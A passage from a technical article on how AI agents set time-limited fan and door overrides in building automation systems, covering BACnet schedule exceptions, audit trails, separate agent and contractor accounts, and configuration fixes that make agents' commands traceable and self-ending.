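| BACnet audit log, if the controller supports one | The server changed the schedule's exceptions at 12:02 | The coordinator, unless the server adds a comment |
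| Fan output in the field controller | The schedule turned the fan on at 07:00 and off at 21:00 | The agent, the server and the event |

An engineer who wonders on Tuesday why the fan ran late would have to trace the fan to its schedule, look for a change in the server's history, and match the time of that change with the agent's log. A direct command at level 10 would have been easier to trace, because the fan's record would have identified the server as the source, but the schedule exception ends more reliably. The agent can make the exception easier to trace by putting a reference to the coordinator's message in the schedule's description or tags.

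The fan stops automatically at 21:00, but the door may not lock. Purdue University's *Override Door State vs. Momentary Unlock*, written for staff who control campus doors, distinguishes a momentary unlock, which relocks the door after a short time, from an override, which keeps it unlocked until someone changes it. The guidance recommends the override for events. If the agent uses it, an operator has to lock the lobby after the guests leave, or the door will still be unlocked on Tuesday. The agent should tell the coordinator this at noon and assign the job to a named person.

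The operator should also delete the old exception at some point. It does nothing after Monday, but a list full of past events makes a mistaken entry harder to notice.

If the event runs on until 22:00, the fan stops while 60 people are still in the room. A wall button that starts a one-hour Timer would let them restart it without involving the agent or the coordinator. The people in the room know best whether they still need air, and they can waste at most an hour of ventilation.

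### How buildings differ from homes

Unlike a home, a large building often has trained staff. Distech Controls' *Histories Guide* (2022), for a product based on Niagara, assumes its readers are HVAC professionals who know how to override equipment correctly. Trained staff still forget overrides, as the studies of commercial buildings show, but the server can send renewal prompts to the operator on duty, whereas a home user may be away.

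Many buildings also have a procedure for changes, such as a work order that a supervisor signs. The work order records who asked for a change and why, which BACnet does not. If an agent puts the work order's number in the schedule's description, an operator can look up the request later. This won't help with the small overrides that staff make on the spot in response to complaints, because few people would open a work order for those.

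Old equipment is a bigger obstacle in buildings. Controllers can stay in service for decades, so one from 2012 may have none of the BACnet features described here unless its maker has updated it. ASHRAE expects buildings to contain devices of different ages and lets a new controller accept commands from an older one under rules an administrator stores in advance. But a message sent through an older hub or router can arrive without proof of the sender's identity, so the newest controls may work in only part of a building.

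Contractors can also make changes harder to trace. An outside company may have programmed the controllers and may log in remotely to maintain them, which is access that households rarely give outsiders. One audit trail that Siemens describes shows the values before and after each change, but it leaves out remote users and deletes entries after a year. A contractor's agent working remotely could make a change that the trail never records. Building managers should give each contractor, and each contractor's agent, a separate account that ends with the contract. Before closing an account, they should review the schedules created through it.

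### What configuration can fix

Owners of recent systems can close several of these gaps without waiting for the standard to change.

| Gap | Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides can last forever | Set a maximum duration | Configuration |
| An agent's changes look like an operator's | Give the agent its own account | Configuration |
| An agent's commands look like the server's | Give the agent its own device number | Configuration, if the controllers can check it |
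| An event's schedule never ends | Use dated exceptions or an effective period | Configuration |
| Nobody can find the original request | Put a work-order number in the description | Configuration and staff discipline |
| Old controllers keep no record of sources | Log every change on the server | Configuration, or new equipment for direct commands |
| A command has no end time of its own | Store an end time beside each priority slot | A new standard |
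| No shared format for the requester and the owner | Add fields that agents can't edit | A new standard |
| One permission covers creating and extending | Add a separate permission for renewal | A new standard, if it is to work across makers |

Adding an end time to BACnet commands would follow a precedent in the standard. A device can already subscribe to another device's readings for a limited period, after which it has to subscribe again. Commands could work the same way, so that a controller would release an "on" command at 21:00 even if the sender had disappeared.

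Such a change would take years to reach most buildings because it would require new controllers or updated software. Until then, the supervisory server is the best place to enforce leases on agents' commands, since it can store the request, prompt an operator about renewal and release the equipment on time. Where a command's failure to end on time would matter, a dated exception or a Timer in the controller is a useful backup.
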